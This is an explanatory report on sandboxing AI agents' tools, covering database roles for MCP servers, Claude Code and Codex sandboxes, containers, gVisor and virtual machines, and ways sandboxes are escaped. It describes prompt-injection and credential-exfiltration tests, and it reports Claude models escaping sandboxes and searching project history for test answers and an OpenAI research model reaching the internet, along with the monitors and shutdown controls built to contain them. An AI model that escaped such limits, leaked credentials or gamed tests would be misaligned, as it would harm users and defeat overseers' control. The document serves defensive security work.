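Many more servers probably have similar flaws. Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, gave a talk in September 2026 called *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*. According to Vivek, the founder of a company that sells database tools, Hildebrand had published a series in July on ways around the read-only modes of 14 servers, including MariaDB's official one. Vivek sorts the causes into incomplete denylists, checks that missed a second statement or a write nested inside a query, and servers that pasted a tool's arguments straight into SQL. At least one attack on PostgreSQL ran code on the host. Vivek's account is second-hand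 and dates Datadog's findings eight months too late, so the details need some caution, but the causes match those in the published advisories.

### The database role as the boundary

PostgreSQL calls its accounts roles and records which tables each one may read or change. It checks these permissions when it runs a statement, after it has parsed the text and worked out which tables are involved, so comments, quotation marks and extra statements can't bypass the check. A role without permission to change a table can't change it directly, whatever queries the MCP server lets through.

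AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server* recommends a role with minimal rights as the main control and describes its denylist as "not a security boundary". The denylist is a second layer that may catch a harmful query early. The operator should never connect the server as a superuser or as the database's main administrator, because those accounts can read stored credentials and bypass rules that hide individual rows.

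The documentation gives an example of a suitable role, which can connect to one database and read the tables in one schema (a named group of tables). It can't create databases or other roles. Its transactions are also read-only by default. AWS Labs describes this as forcing them to be read-only, but PostgreSQL's manual states that a session can override the default for an individual transaction, so the firm protection comes from the permissions the role doesn't have.

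AWS Labs includes the option that allows writing in its sample configurations, which slightly undermines its advice. In a note below one sample, it says the option is included only as an illustration and tells readers to remove it if they don't want it. Someone who copies the sample without reading the note gets a server that can write to the database, so a read-only sample would have been safer.

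A read-only transaction is still useful alongside a restricted role. PostgreSQL lets a developer write a function that runs with its owner's rights, and by default every role may call a new function. If such a function updates customer records, a role that can only read them could still change them by calling it, which would make the function a confused deputy. A read-only transaction blocks the update even inside the function, as long as the query can't end the transaction first.

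Levin's company, VillageSQL, instead runs the MCP server inside the database process and stores the rules for agents as database settings. This removes the extra process and the extra copy of the credential, but a memory error in the MCP server could then expose the database process. Microsoft (2026) describes a server that offers agents only the tables, views and stored procedures that an administrator lists, and can limit which columns each role sees. This allowlist restricts data rather than SQL, and it can still permit too much. Microsoft's simplified example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers.

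### What a read-only role still allows

The table shows what happens if an agent uses AWS Labs' example role and the MCP server's own checks fail.

| The agent's query tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete customer records | Refused, because the role may only read them |
| Start a program on the database server | Refused, because the role lacks that special permission |
| Read a table in a schema outside the grant | Refused |
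| Read a table that the same administrator adds to the schema later | Allowed, because the example grants access to future tables too |
| Shorten the time limit for its session | Allowed, and the change may affect the next user of a pooled connection |
| End the session of another person using the same MCP server | Allowed, because both sessions belong to the same role |
| Copy every customer's name and address | Allowed, if they are in a table the role can read |

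Automatic access to future tables is convenient because the agent keeps working as the database grows. But if someone adds a table of salaries to the schema next year, the agent can read it immediately, even though nobody decided that it should. This reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults. An operator can restore the principle by leaving the automatic grant out of the example and granting access to each new table separately.

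Operators can narrow the role further. PostgreSQL can grant access to individual columns, much as SQLite's authorizer can hide them. An administrator can also create a view, which is a saved query that works like a table, and let the role read the view but not the table underneath. A view of customers might include region and total spending but omit names and addresses. This takes more work than granting access to a whole schema, and the agent won't be able to answer some reasonable questions.

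Limiting the size of query results protects secrecy only modestly. DBHub, an MCP server for several kinds of database, has a read-only mode, a row limit and a time limit, but the security company UpGuard still considers it more likely to expose data than MCP servers for services that are already public. A limit of 1,000 rows stops an agent from copying a million records in one query, but the agent can request the next 1,000 in another. Row limits do help keep the database available, as do time limits if the MCP server enforces them itself instead of relying on a PostgreSQL setting that the query may be able to change.

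Making a database read-only may not stop an attacker from stealing data. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) describes a scenario in which text planted in a support ticket leads an agent to leak private records that its account is allowed to read.

The role also depends on the database engine being free of serious bugs. On 14 May 2026, PostgreSQL's developers released security updates that fixed flaws including a memory error. According to VPN Central's *PostgreSQL fixes code execution and SQL injection vulnerabilities in security update*, the error could let a database user with few rights run code as the operating-system account that runs PostgreSQL. In November, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported flaws that researchers at the company depthfirst had found in Oracle's database, PostgreSQL and MySQL. According to Antipov (2026), in *MySQL ошиблась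 всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE*, an account with almost no rights could be enough to take over the server.

Flaws like these are much harder to find and exploit than a missing word in a denylist, so a restricted role is a far better boundary than a text check. But operators still need to install database updates promptly. An agent that runs SQL from untrusted sources should query a separate copy of the data on a machine that holds no other secrets.

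## Coding agents: from approval prompts to operating-system sandboxes

A database role can confine an agent that only sends queries, but a coding agent needs much broader access. It edits files, installs packages and runs tests, mostly by sending commands to a shell, a program that starts other programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way and can run on a developer's own computer.

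When the model outputs a command, the agent's software passes it to a shell. Without a sandbox, the command runs with the developer's full ambient authority. It can also run code that neither the model nor the developer has read. For example, running a project's tests executes whatever code is in the test files.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic calls this the simplest possible defence, and thought it could work because most users were developers, who can read shell commands and judge the risk. The prompts also didn't stop approved commands from working, since they ran just as they would in the developer's own terminal.

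Claude Code approved some commands automatically to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives the examples of `echo`, which prints text, and `cat`, which displays a file. With an allowlist like this, an unfamiliar command causes a prompt instead of running automatically. But the list is checked against the command's text, so an unsafe command can be approved. `cat` can display a file that contains secrets, and a setting placed in front of a familiar command can change which program runs.

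Approval fatigue means that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of the launch. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users approved something harmful. Careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. This could be fatigue, or a deliberate choice to watch the overall direction of the work instead of each step.

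Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox where most commands could run without a prompt. In internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, which a product could eliminate by approving everything. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether they do. Whether the change made users safer depends on what a command can do inside the sandbox.

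Anthropic has also handed many approvals to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August 2026, and reported that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. According to figures Anthropic published in May, the classifier blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

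### One command in Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands. Suppose a developer has turned on the sandbox, allowed sandboxed commands to run without prompts, and asked Claude to run a project's tests.

1. Claude requests the command, and Claude Code compares its text with the developer's permission rules. A rule that forbids the command still blocks it.
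2. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that restricts which files a process can use and needs no administrator rights. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a sandbox framework built into the system.
3. The tests save their results. They can write to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any other directories the developer has added. The operating system refuses most other writes.
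4. The tests start a helper program. The same limits apply to the helper and to anything it starts, so a command can't avoid them by passing its work to another program.
5. The helper tries to download a file. It has no direct route to the network and must go through a proxy, a program that relays connections. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox, much as a browser keeps its broker process outside the renderer.
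6. The proxy looks for the site's name on an allowlist, which starts empty. If the name isn't there, the developer decides whether to allow the connection. In auto mode, Claude names the sites that a command needs and the classifier reviews them.

The permission rules in step 1 can check only a command's text. The sandbox restricts the running process, so it works, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests."

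Even inside the working directory, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, and hooks, which are scripts that a program runs automatically at certain points. A command that could edit these files could give itself more permissions or arrange for code to run later outside the sandbox. DuckDB's operators lock its configuration for a similar reason.

Settings can also be dangerous before any command runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed input from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, an attacker could add a hook to a project's settings, and the hook would run as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running the project's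 configuration.

### Why files and the network need limits together

If a sandbox limits files but not the network, a hostile command can send out anything it can read. Limiting only the network also leaves a gap, because the command can change a start-up file or Claude Code's settings and gain network access the next time the developer opens a terminal or starts a session. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic recommends this only when users trust that the work won't widen its own access.

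Anthropic tested its defences in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would work, either blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

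By default, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the first of these. A sandboxed command can write to few places but can read most of the machine, including the files where developers usually keep their keys. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so developers have to name each one.

The network limit therefore has to protect those secrets, but it also has weaknesses. By default, the proxy can read the name of the site but not the contents of an encrypted connection. If a developer allows a broad site such as GitHub, a command may be able to upload data there. Hostile code may also be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

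Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real key. When the command contacts an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, so the command can use the key but can't copy it. This depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic.

The cloud version of Claude Code has a similar arrangement for git, the system most developers use to store and share code. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real credential. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks each request before attaching the credential, for example to ensure that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the project.

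### What the sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in early December 2026. Auto mode is on by default for several paid plans, so many users probably rely on a model's judgment of each command without a sandbox to limit what the command can do.

Even when it is on, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. Local MCP servers and the user's hooks also run outside it, with the user's full access. If a developer hides a file from sandboxed commands, Claude can still open it with its file-reading tool unless a separate permission rule prevents this.

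Those tools depend on checks inside Claude Code, and these checks can fail. According to its changelog, version 2.1.251 fixed a flaw involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. If a link's target changed after the permission check, the file tools could follow the link to the new target and read or write outside the approved location.

Several settings can also let shell commands out:

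- On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Elsewhere on Windows, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has told it to stop instead. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may request to run it again outside. If the developer once wrote a rule to skip prompts for that command, the rule approves the unsandboxed retry too.
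- Developers can exclude commands from the sandbox. Docker and most database clients don't work inside it, so some developers need to. If they exclude a program that runs scripts, Claude can write a script in the working directory and run it with the developer's full access.

The third case is easy to miss because a rule meant to reduce prompts also removes the boundary that made fewer prompts reasonable. A strict mode disables these retries. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

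Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products. He praises Anthropic's May account as an exception. The documentation discloses these gaps, but users still have to read it and change the defaults.

### How Codex compares

Codex uses similar technology but enables it by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The table compares the two products running on a developer's computer.

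| | Claude Code, December 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On by default |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds | The current workspace, including temporary directories |
| Network access from the sandbox | Through a proxy whose allowlist starts empty | Off |
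| A project's git data | Hooks and configuration are read-only | The whole git directory is read-only |
| Windows without the Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Codex is more restrictive by default, but if a developer turns on network access, commands can contact any address. To limit them to chosen sites, the developer must also turn on a proxy. Claude Code's sandbox uses a proxy by default.

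Codex asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, so its prompts mostly concern unusual requests. Developers can have a model review these requests instead. If the model fails or takes too long, the action does not run. Developers can also turn off both the sandbox and the prompts, but OpenAI labels this option dangerous and does not recommend it.

By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes the agent less likely to read an attacker's instructions, but OpenAI still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted.

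The cloud version of Codex can use the network and the developer's credentials to install software while it sets up a container. It removes the credentials before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer allows internet access. A prompt injection in the project's files therefore can't make the agent send out those credentials. However, an offline agent can't install a package it later finds it needs.

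OpenAI sets limits for its own staff that individual developers can't relax. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires Codex to run inside the sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and ordinary containers all leave untrusted code on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. A container gives a group of processes their own files and network, so they seem to have a machine to themselves, but their requests still go to the host's kernel. Code may escape through a flaw in that kernel, or because the operator has granted the container too many privileges.

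gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. When code in the container tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further by giving the code a complete kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor keeps this guest system separate from the host.

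| Isolation | What the untrusted code deals with directly | What has to fail before it controls the host | Where Anthropic uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | The host's kernel | The kernel or the sandbox's rules | Claude Code's shell commands |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The kernel or the container's configuration | An optional outer boundary for Claude Code |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel | gVisor, then the limits around gVisor itself | Code that Claude runs in claude.ai |
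| Virtual machine | A separate guest kernel | The hypervisor or a connection to the host | Claude Cowork |

Anthropic chose among these partly based on what each product needs to access. Code in claude.ai, its chat service, runs on Anthropic's servers and needs no access to the user's computer. The main danger is that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's systems. Each session gets a gVisor container with temporary files. Claude Code needs the developer's tools and files, so it uses the lighter sandbox.

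Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork's virtual machine can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user selects and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

A stronger boundary doesn't protect what the user places inside it, so code in Cowork's virtual machine could still damage the selected folder. To limit the damage, Cowork can make a folder read-only or let the agent change files but not delete them. It must also work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may use it.

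At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic later moved the software that runs the agent's loop outside the machine, while the code the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed to reach other programs such as databases. The move may have been necessary, but it gives up more protection, because the virtual machine no longer limits the damage from a flaw in one of those servers.

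Isolation also made the agent harder to monitor. The security software that companies often install on employees' computers can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Across its products, Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held, while its own additions failed. In its most serious incident, a proxy it had written let files out through an approved address. This experience comes from one company and covers only the failures it knows about, but it is a good reason to use established isolation software and to focus security reviews on the parts built around it.

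### Models as capable adversaries

Developers of these sandboxes also have to consider that a model may look for a way out. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects more capable models to make fewer obvious mistakes but be better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

The UK AI Security Institute has found that models can exploit misconfigured containers, so operators should avoid loosening a container's settings just to make an agent work. They may be tempted to do so when a bubblewrap sandbox has to run inside an ordinary container, which may block operations that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code offers a weaker sandbox mode for this situation, but Anthropic advises using it only if the outer container already provides enough isolation.

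OpenAI suggests configuring the container to provide the necessary isolation and turning off Codex's inner sandbox. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything it can send out of the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

OpenAI has applied stricter containment to models it is still training. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Since the pause, frontier training has had no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Campbell (2026) reported the change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* and linked it to a series of incidents.

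Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. They can still practise finding and reading pages, but nothing they send can reach a real website as long as the isolation holds. This removes a problem coding agents still have, because even a short list of approved sites may include one that accepts uploads.

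OpenAI also prepares for the isolation to fail. Its monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This limits how long an escaped model can keep working, but a model can send out a stolen credential in much less time, so OpenAI still needs to keep credentials away from the models.

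## The recurring ways out, and how flags and capabilities compare

The eight cases span different languages, engines and decades, but their escapes fall into a few classes. Researchers who tested sandboxes in bulk found similar repetition. In *Sanddriller*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) ran 46,606 JavaScript programs and altered copies of them inside six sandboxes. They sorted the resulting 115,085 security violations and 48 crashes into 13 distinct problems. Holzinger and colleagues needed only nine weaknesses to describe their 61 Java exploits.

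### Eight classes of escape

In the table, a repair "lasted" if developers kept it and built on it, even if they later had to fix mistakes in it. A side channel reveals data through effects such as timing, as Spectre does.

| Way out | Two cases | Repair that lasted | Repair that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operation nobody checked | Arc's query filter; pysandbox's block on opening files | Arc: the engine opens only files in listed directories | Arc: adding the missing function names to a denylist |
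| A reference that leads back to the host | vm2's error objects; n8n's expressions | n8n: separate memory in V8 isolates | vm2: cleaning one more kind of error each time |
| A new language feature the guard predates | vm2 and WebAssembly; rexec and Python's new-style classes | Python: withdrawing rexec | vm2: removing new features by name |
| A checker that reads the input differently from the engine | n8n's property names; SQL comments in AWS Labs' MySQL server | Database permissions, which the engine checks after parsing | n8n: further checks on property names |
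| A confused deputy | Java's class library; Chromium's browser process | Chromium: releasing passwords by the browser's own record of the page | Java: patching one library method at a time |
| State left behind between runs | Anthropic's PostgreSQL server; ProxySQL's tool | Datadog's patch: a new connection for each call | A database account with fewer permissions |
| A memory error in the engine | Redis's Lua interpreter; Chrome's V8 | Chrome: running the engine in a process with few rights | Redis: fixing each error, after which others appeared |
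| A side channel | Web pages sharing a browser process; Firecracker virtual machines | Chrome: keeping other sites' data out of the process | Browsers: making clocks less precise |

Most of the failed repairs blocked one specific thing, such as a function, property or feature, and attackers found something similar that the repair didn't cover. The lasting repairs mostly enforced the limit at a point every route had to pass through, or removed what the attacker wanted. But some have had much longer to fail than others. Chrome has run its engine in restricted processes since 2008, while n8n's isolates are recent. Python's repair lasted only because its developers gave up the feature.

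Many escapes belong to more than one class. All 15 known vm2 escapes that AlHamdan and Staicu examined involved a reference leading back to the host. They also found a new escape that used a recent JavaScript feature for loading more code. It worked against both vm2 and SandTrap, a sandbox for automation rules on connected devices. The maintainers of both disabled the feature inside their sandboxes, but this doesn't protect against similar features added later.

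A sandbox can also break when a tool it depends on changes. ADsafe, an early sandbox for scripts in web pages, relied on a separate program, JSLint, to deal with dangerous operations before the script ran. Recent versions of JSLint no longer do this, so some trivial escapes from ADsafe now work.

Side channels can cross boundaries that stop the other classes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run code written by AI agents. It cites Spectre-type attacks against Firecracker, which runs code in small virtual machines, but leaves side channels out of the comparison because it assumes that each operator has the machine to itself. An operator that serves several customers from one machine can't make that assumption.

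### When the engine gains a new function

Engines keep gaining functions, so one way to compare the five enforcement points is to ask how each handles a function added after setup. Suppose a database's next release adds a function that previews files on disk. The operator installs the release and changes nothing else, and a hostile query calls the function on the password file.

| Enforcement point | Does the query get the file? |
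|---|---|
| Text check | With a denylist, yes, until someone adds the function's name. With an allowlist, no, provided the check finds every function name in the query |
| Flag | Yes, if the function's developer forgot to check the flag. No, if the flag controls the layer that opens all files |
| Engine hook | No, if the engine calls the hook for the new function and the host refuses anything it doesn't recognise |
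| Capability | No, unless the host has granted a reference that covers the file |
| Operating-system sandbox | No, if the kernel's rules exclude the file. The function can still read anything else the engine's process may read |

A denylist or an ordinary flag leaves a new function open unless somebody remembers to restrict it, whereas a capability design leaves it closed unless somebody grants it access. This is the argument for fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that in a large system "some objects will be inadequately considered" (reproduced in Levchenko's university course material, *Principles*, 2017).

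The same mechanism can pass the test for one kind of addition and fail it for another. Fossil's authorizer would block a new table of passwords but permit a new function that reads files, because its allowlist covers only tables.

When a new function is added, capabilities keep sandboxed code contained only if the function doesn't give that code the host's powers. Node.js's new WebAssembly functions gave code in vm2 those powers. A WebAssembly module running by itself is safer in this respect, because it can't call a new host function until the host supplies it as an import.

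Kernels also gain functions, and operating-system sandboxes differ in how they treat the new ones. In 2019 Linux gained io_uring, a faster way of reading and writing data, which has since had a series of serious memory errors. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, gVisor responds to a request for io_uring as though it doesn't exist. gVisor's own process may make only 84 kinds of request to the real kernel. Daytona, a product based on ordinary containers, starts them with full privileges, which turns off the usual filter and exposes all of the kernel's 400-plus kinds of request. In the study's tests of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks, code could reach five in gVisor and 11 in Daytona. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, but under Daytona's settings any new kind of request would be open from the day it was added.

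### The odds of remembering everything

Suppose an engine has 1,000 operations that each need a check, and its developers have a 0.1% chance of missing each check. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the engine probably has at least one gap.

The number of operations is realistic, since more than 1,000 methods in Java's library had to check permissions. The 0.1% is only an assumption, so other values are worth trying.

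| Operations | Chance of missing each | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Cutting the number of operations to a tenth helps as much as making the developers ten times more careful. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small, simple designs for a related reason. Ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted routes into a system, so someone has to inspect the design line by line to find them, which is practical only if the design is small.

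The calculation also applies to operations added over time. If each release adds 50 operations, the developers have a 95% chance of covering all 50 in a given release. After 20 releases, the chance that they have covered every added operation is again 37%.

It is unrealistic to treat flaws in different operations as independent, because one misunderstanding often affects many operations. Holzinger and colleagues estimate that changing or replacing the Java methods that trusted their immediate caller would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. Three escapes published in November 2025 came from a mistake in how runc, a program that starts containers, sets up special system files. The same mistake was behind at least three earlier escapes.

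If the 1,000 operations fall into 20 groups of 50, and developers either cover or miss each group entirely, the chance of missing none rises to 98% at the same 0.1% risk per operation. However, a single mistake then leaves 50 operations open. Differences in difficulty slightly lower the chance from the original 37%. If developers never miss 990 familiar operations but have a 10% chance of missing each of ten obscure ones, the chance of missing none is 35%. All three versions average one miss, yet the chance of missing none ranges from 35% to 98%, so the 37% is an illustration and not an estimate for any real engine.

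A capability design replaces the 1,000 checks with a list of grants. A host that makes ten grants, with a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, will get them all right about 90% of the time, even though its error rate per grant is ten times the rate per check. This advantage shrinks as the number of grants grows, and a single wrong grant can expose a whole disk.

### The case for flags

An operator can turn on a flag with one line of configuration, without rewriting the host program or the queries. A flag also stops most accidents, because an agent that misreads an instruction isn't looking for a function the flag doesn't cover. If mistakes are the main worry and the data isn't very sensitive, a flag may be enough.

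Capabilities usually require more work, and they can break programs. In AlHamdan and Staicu's tests, the only sandbox with no escapes was ses, a library that provides Hardened JavaScript, but it also had the most runtime errors and timeouts. The researchers suggest that freezing the built-in objects may improve isolation but stop some legitimate code from running. Some of the errors occurred because the tests gave programs only two host functions, so ordinary users might have fewer problems.

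Developers have mostly chosen convenience. In October 2022, vm2 had about 3.5 million downloads a week, ses about 17,500 and isolated-vm about 12,000. AlHamdan and Staicu think developers avoided sandboxes like isolated-vm because these were slower and made it hard to share complex data with the host.

Detailed rules are a burden in any design. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* (Maass et al., 2016) reviewed ten years of research from five leading conferences. More than two-thirds of the sandboxes had fixed rules chosen by their developers. Nearly all the flexible ones required users to write rules by hand, which can introduce security flaws. None of the papers listed a way of managing these rules among its contributions. A one-page summary of the review adds that people use sandboxes incorrectly, which reduces their benefits. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*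 (2024) describes an earlier survey that attributed limited adoption to usability problems and complicated policies. These findings favour a simple flag over a long list of grants.

Developers who use capabilities often grant too much, sometimes without realising it. In isolated-vm, a reference to a single host function let untrusted code run any code in the host. The maintainers at first replied that users already knew about the problem, but fixed it after AlHamdan and Staicu showed them several programs that contained the mistake.

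Automating the grants doesn't fully solve this. *NodeShield* (2025) describes a tool that limits Node.js programs to a declared list of powers, which is closer to an allowlist than to Hardy's capabilities. It stopped all but two of 29 known escape techniques, while 11 got past an older tool. But NodeShield can produce the list by analysing the program's code. For the tests, the researchers had to rewrite the programs so the analysis wouldn't grant the power each attack needed. A malicious program that uses a power openly might therefore receive it, unless a person reviews the list.

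Two older objections to capabilities are weaker. Critics argued that nobody can withdraw a capability once another program has it, and that programs can pass capabilities on without limit. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) answers both. If Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file, she can give him a reference to a go-between that forwards his requests, and switch the go-between off later. If Bob has shared that reference with Ted, Ted loses access too. Alice also can't pass anything to Bob unless she already has a reference to him, so a host can confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to anything outside the group.

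Java's failures are better evidence against mixing capabilities with lookup by name than against capabilities themselves. Holzinger and colleagues concluded from Java's leaked internal classes that capability-based protection is very hard to implement securely. However, 31 of their exploits loaded classes that should have been out of reach, and 20 of those did it by getting trusted code to make the request, most often by looking up a class by name. In the systems Miller and colleagues defend, knowing a name gives no access. Holzinger and colleagues' warning still matters in practice, because many hosts add capabilities to an engine that can also open things by name.

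Flags and capabilities both depend on a correct engine, because an attacker who can corrupt its memory may be able to change a flag or forge a reference. The 19 bugs that Bars and colleagues found in the V8 sandbox show that a layer built to contain such errors can have errors too. Virtual machines have the same problem. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that in the first half of 2026, developers disclosed memory errors in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor that might let code escape to the host. Nobody had published a complete attack using either one.

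### The bias in published flaws

Published flaws reflect which systems people have studied and don't measure how many attacks succeeded. AlHamdan and Staicu found no public advisories for five JavaScript sandboxes that rely on separate processes, threads or isolates, but when they examined the five themselves, they found serious weaknesses in two, isolated-vm and jailed. They also suggest that vm2 has the longest list of known flaws partly because it is popular.

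The engines behind newer products have the same problem. In the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four published flaws in runc, all of them escapes, and none in libkrun, which runs small virtual machines. They decline to rank libkrun on this measure because its developers have no fuzzing programme (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) and far fewer people follow the project than follow runc. They also point out that a project with a higher count may have had more security work.

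Neither a published fix nor a count of each engine's flaws shows when users were protected. gVisor's developers fixed four flaws between 165 and 458 days before the public entries appeared, so users who updated regularly were protected early. Arrakis, a product built on Cloud Hypervisor, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days when the study was written, and lacked fixes for two serious flaws.

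This bias affects the comparison between flags and capabilities. Far more people use and attack vm2 than ses, so the shorter list of failures for ses is weak evidence that its design is better. AlHamdan and Staicu ran the same tests on both, and their results are stronger evidence, though their tool searched mainly for the kind of reference that had already broken vm2.

Comparable tests are scarce. Maass and colleagues found that 22 of the 42 papers that tested their security claims used data that other researchers couldn't obtain. Many researchers argued, in effect, that their sandbox was secure because its design was secure. Over the ten years the study covered, researchers got better at measuring how much their sandboxes slowed programs down, but no better at testing whether they were secure.

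## Which lessons carry over to agents' tools

A database can treat an agent's SQL the same way it treats a stranger's, so much of what operators learned from earlier sandboxes applies unchanged. But an agent makes many calls for one task, so limits that applied to single queries have to apply to the whole task. An agent can also do serious harm using only calls that its operator permits, which a sandbox doesn't stop.

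### What applies unchanged

An agent's limits still belong outside the language it writes code in. CPython is no easier to confine when a model writes the program, and a capable model can probably find a gap in a text filter faster than a person can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for enforcing policy at the agent's "action boundary", where its requests cross into trusted software. That software checks each request against the policy before responding, whatever the model intended.

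Each task should also run under an account with narrow permissions. Developers of ordinary applications often use one broad database account, which is tolerable because they wrote the queries in advance. Nobody knows an agent's queries in advance, so the account's permissions have to limit what those queries can reach. An agent that looks up one customer's order needs an account that can read only that customer's rows.

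Choosing the right permissions automatically is difficult. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. One defence, which picks the relevant tools at the start and blocks the rest, cut GPT-4o's task completion rate from 53% to 8%, because it often blocked tools that the agent later needed. Blocking too many tools is the safer error, but an operator whose agent fails nine tasks in ten will probably widen its permissions. Identities with narrow permissions suit recurring jobs best, because someone can work out the permissions once.

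Starting from a clean state carries over too, but an agent has more state to clear. Datadog's patch for Anthropic's PostgreSQL server closed the database connection after each call. Closing the connection doesn't remove a hostile web page from the agent's conversation or a file the agent wrote to its working directory, and either could influence a later, unrelated task. A new task should therefore get a new conversation and fresh files as well as a new connection, though the agent then has to reread useful background.

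### From limits on a query to limits on a task

Suppose an operator stops every query after 30 seconds. An agent can still keep the database busy for about 3 hours and 20 minutes by making 400 calls that each finish just within the limit. If it divides its work among ten subagents that each do the same, they use more than 33 hours of database time.

A task's budget has to cover its subagents' work. *Budget*, a page in the manual for Docker's agent software, explains that separate budgets for each agent would let a run multiply its limit by starting more agents. Ten subagents with a limit of 50 cents each could spend $5 in total. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a shared limit for the company's Managed Agents service.

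| | Docker's run-wide budget | Anthropic's session budget |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Money, tokens or working time | Money, at Anthropic's list prices |
| If the developer sets nothing | No limit | No limit |
| When the software checks it | Between turns | Before each model request |
| At the limit | The run ends | The session pauses, and resumes if someone raises or removes the budget |
| A model with no known price | Adds nothing to the total, with a warning | The session can't start |
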